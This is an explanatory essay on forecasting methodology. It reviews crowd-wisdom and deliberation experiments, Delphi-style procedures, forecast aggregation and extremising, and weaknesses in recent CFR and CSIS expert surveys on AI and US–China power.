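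Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, asked 5,180 people at a live event to answer general-knowledge questions alone. The participants then formed groups of five and had a minute to discuss each question and agree on an answer. The average of four groups' answers had an error 49 percent smaller than the average of 1,400 individual first estimates.

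These results conflict less than they seem to. One difference is that Lorenz's students saw only numbers, while Navajas's groups could exchange reasons. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, repeated the second experiment in chatrooms and read the conversations. Some groups pooled their first guesses. Others worked out a new answer from its parts, for instance by treating the Eiffel Tower as 100 storeys of 3.5 metres each. These groups made somewhat smaller errors. Groups that worked from the parts also did better when the researchers assigned the methods at random.

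Another difference is that Navajas and colleagues averaged the answers of several separate groups. One group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first estimates, and discussion helped only when three or more groups were averaged. Discussion made the members of each group more alike but pushed the groups further apart, so their errors partly cancelled. An organiser with 20 experts might therefore do better with four panels of five than with one panel of 20. But people guessing the height of the Eiffel Tower have no shared political or professional reason to lean one way, and AI strategy experts may have one. If all four panels already lean toward the race claim, discussion could push them all further, and averaging wouldn't remove the error.

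Whether discussion helps also depends on where people start. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2021) put 4,000 people into groups of 20. Half the groups chatted freely, and the other half exchanged only numerical estimates. Neither method reliably made the average estimate more accurate. Free discussion improved it in 69 percent of groups when most members started on the same side of the average as the truth, but in only 40 percent when most started on the other side.

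Suppose six analysts estimate China's lag at 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 18 months, for an average of seven. Five of the six would pull the group in the right direction if the true lag is 5.5 months, but only one would if it is nine. In the experiment, the most talkative person swayed the group but was no more accurate than anyone else. Almaatouq and colleagues add that concentrated influence can help when a few wild guesses distort the average, and tends to hurt when there are none.

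Sample size may also explain some of the conflict. Becker, Brackbill and Centola argue that Lorenz's experiment was too small to detect the modest improvement they found. An organiser can't know in advance whether the true answer is above or below the group's average, so the safest course is to record private answers first and give everyone equal time to speak.

### Share reasons before totals, then let people revise

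The best-known procedure for exchanging views without a meeting is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and comments, and answer again. In an early exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the range narrowed greatly over later rounds, but nobody could check whether the answers had become more accurate.

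Anonymity keeps famous names from carrying extra weight. But if the summary includes the group's average, people may move toward it without learning anything about the subject, as Lorenz's students did. An organiser can reduce this risk by changing what people see:

1. An editor removes the names and merges duplicate reasons, so that an argument from ten people appears once.
2. The experts read the reasons, ask written questions and revise their probabilities.
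3. The organiser releases the totals only after everyone has revised.

Withholding the totals keeps experts from learning that, say, ten competent colleagues disagree with them, which is useful to know. But the organiser has all the numbers and can allow for that disagreement when combining them. Another round after the totals are released would show how much seeing them changes people's answers.

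The organiser should publish the full spread of answers from both rounds. If only the second round appears, readers can't tell whether the experts agreed from the start. The organiser can leave out names so nobody feels embarrassed about changing their mind.

Exchanging reasons may change very little. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's forecasts and reasons.

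The institute offered rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to reward, so on long-range questions it also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. This gives people a reason to study opposing views, but it could also encourage them to guess the consensus. An organiser should therefore collect these predictions separately from people's own forecasts.

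After months of discussion, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The organisers reported that few people had changed their minds, even among the most active participants. In a smaller follow-up in 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent about eight weeks on the same disagreement, and the gap between them barely narrowed.

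These participants weren't just copying whoever spoke last, but each group may have absorbed a common view long before the tournament began, and no procedure can undo that. Careful forecasting also didn't prevent a shared mistake. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median expert gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

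### Choose between the mean, the median and something more extreme

A simple average works badly when a few answers are enormous. The students in Lorenz's study estimated the population density of Switzerland, which is 184 people per square kilometre. The mean of their first answers was 2,644 and the median was 130. Across all six questions, the mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate only 21 percent of the time. The geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* answers, was closer 77 percent of the time.

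Estimates of China's chip supply could be just as lopsided. If three analysts say 100,000, 200,000 and 4 million, the mean is 1.4 million, the geometric mean is about 430,000 and the median is 200,000. The median is the easiest to explain and the hardest for one person to distort. But using it would also mean ignoring the third analyst, who may have found a huge smuggling operation that the others missed. The analysts' reasons should show whether that happened.

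With probabilities, an average can be too cautious. Suppose five experts begin at even odds, and each finds a different piece of evidence that moves them to 60 percent. Someone who had all five pieces would say 88 percent, although nobody on the panel went above 60. If all five had read the same report, 60 percent would be right. Forecasters call the adjustment extremising, and a simple version is:

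**combined odds = starting odds × (typical likelihood ratio)^k**

The typical likelihood ratio is the factor by which the average expert moved from the starting odds. The exponent *k* is the number of independent pieces of evidence, between 1 and the number of experts. In the example the ratio is 1.5, so a *k* of 2 gives 69 percent.

The starting odds matter as much as *k*. Suppose the experts say 40 percent and *k* is 2. If they all started at 20 percent, their evidence favoured the claim and the combined answer is 64 percent. If they started at 50 percent, their evidence counted against it and the combined answer is 31 percent. Software that pushes every forecast away from 50 percent would lower the forecast in the first case, when it should rise to 64 percent.

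AI strategy experts share many sources, so any adjustment to their first-round answers should be small. Their second-round answers usually need no adjustment, because by then each expert has accounted for the others' evidence. The unadjusted median should always appear beside any adjusted figure.

*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* suggests another approach, using how strongly each person resists the group. An organiser who has both rounds can see who changed their answers and who didn't. Resistance is useful information if the people who know most are also the hardest to sway. That may be true when people estimate China's electricity supply, but when they judge its leaders' intentions, the most stubborn may simply have the strongest political views.

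### Two current surveys

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts about AI and world power in 2035. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses from April to June 2026, of which 237 were complete. CFR asked respondents how confident they were and published the spread of their answers. When asked how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI, respondents clustered toward the two ends of the scale, with only 10 percent near the middle, so an average would have reflected the views of few of the respondents.

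The survey did less well on the earlier steps. CFR recruited respondents from its own members and a network of partner institutes rather than choosing them for the evidence they held. Of those who gave their details, 84 percent were based in North America, 3 percent were based in East Asia and the Pacific, and 39 percent considered themselves familiar with the technical side of AI.

The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, gave respondents a slider from "2-3 actors" to "dozens of actors" without defining an actor. Someone who expected eight actors might have set it at 30 out of 100, and would then apparently have been counted among the 46 percent whom Brandt and Segal describe as expecting two or three.

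In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal suggest that the experts split because some expect larger models to keep improving and others expect cheaper ones to catch up. That is plausible, but CFR didn't ask people to explain this estimate. Requiring a one-sentence explanation could have tested Brandt and Segal's suggestion. The survey also had only one round, so nobody could respond to an argument from the other side.

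CFR asked experts whether the most likely outcome in 2035 was a "U.S.–China duopoly", dominance by one of the two countries, or a wider field. An expert could choose any of these without believing that either government is trying to reach AGI first, so the 350 responses don't show how many experts accept the race claim.

*Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 CSIS survey of 79 former American officials and China experts. Most had more than 20 years of experience and were proficient in Mandarin, so they probably had much more direct evidence about China than CFR's respondents. But none of the 17 questions was about AI, so the survey doesn't measure what they think of the race claim.

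The CSIS survey shows how hard it is to score answers about intentions. About half the experts thought China saw the United States as a "strategic competitor" and almost as many chose "adversary", but no event could settle who was right. The experts also split roughly into thirds on whether relations in 2026 would become more antagonistic, more cooperative or stay about the same. CSIS could have made that question checkable by tying it to tariff rates or the number of meetings between the two presidents.

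Lin and colleagues also say that 3 percent on one question represents a single respondent, although one person out of 79 is about 1 percent. Publishing the number of answers to each question would clear this up. CSIS already knows how to reach the right people, so if it runs the survey again, it could add the four sample questions and ask respondents to give their reasons privately.

### What the procedure costs

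CFR's single round took nearly seven weeks, and two rounds with an editor in between could easily take longer. By then a new model may have changed the capability gap, so the full procedure is better suited to questions whose answers change slowly, such as what China's leaders want.

Experts are busy, and some drop out with every extra step. CFR's survey was meant to take about 12 minutes, yet 119 people stopped after the first two of its four sections. Paying experts helps keep them, as does asking four questions instead of 20. To keep dropouts from distorting the result, the organiser should measure change only among people who answered both times.

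Giving everyone's estimate equal weight can also waste expertise. Suppose one chip analyst's estimates have an average squared error of 1, and nine generalists' estimates each have an average squared error of 9. If all their errors are independent, the simple average of the ten has an average squared error of 0.82, slightly better than the analyst alone. If the nine generalists rely on the same faulty report and make the same mistake, that figure rises to 7.3.

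The organiser could give more weight to people who do well on test questions with known answers. This works best when the test resembles the real question, since someone who remembers chip shipments accurately may have no special insight into the Chinese leadership. Equal weights are easier to defend to people who dislike the result, so the organiser could publish the results under both weightings.

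When a decision can't wait, the private first round is the part to keep. An official could email the four questions to a dozen people who have different kinds of evidence, ask for probabilities and reasons by the following evening, and ask them not to discuss the questions with anyone before replying.
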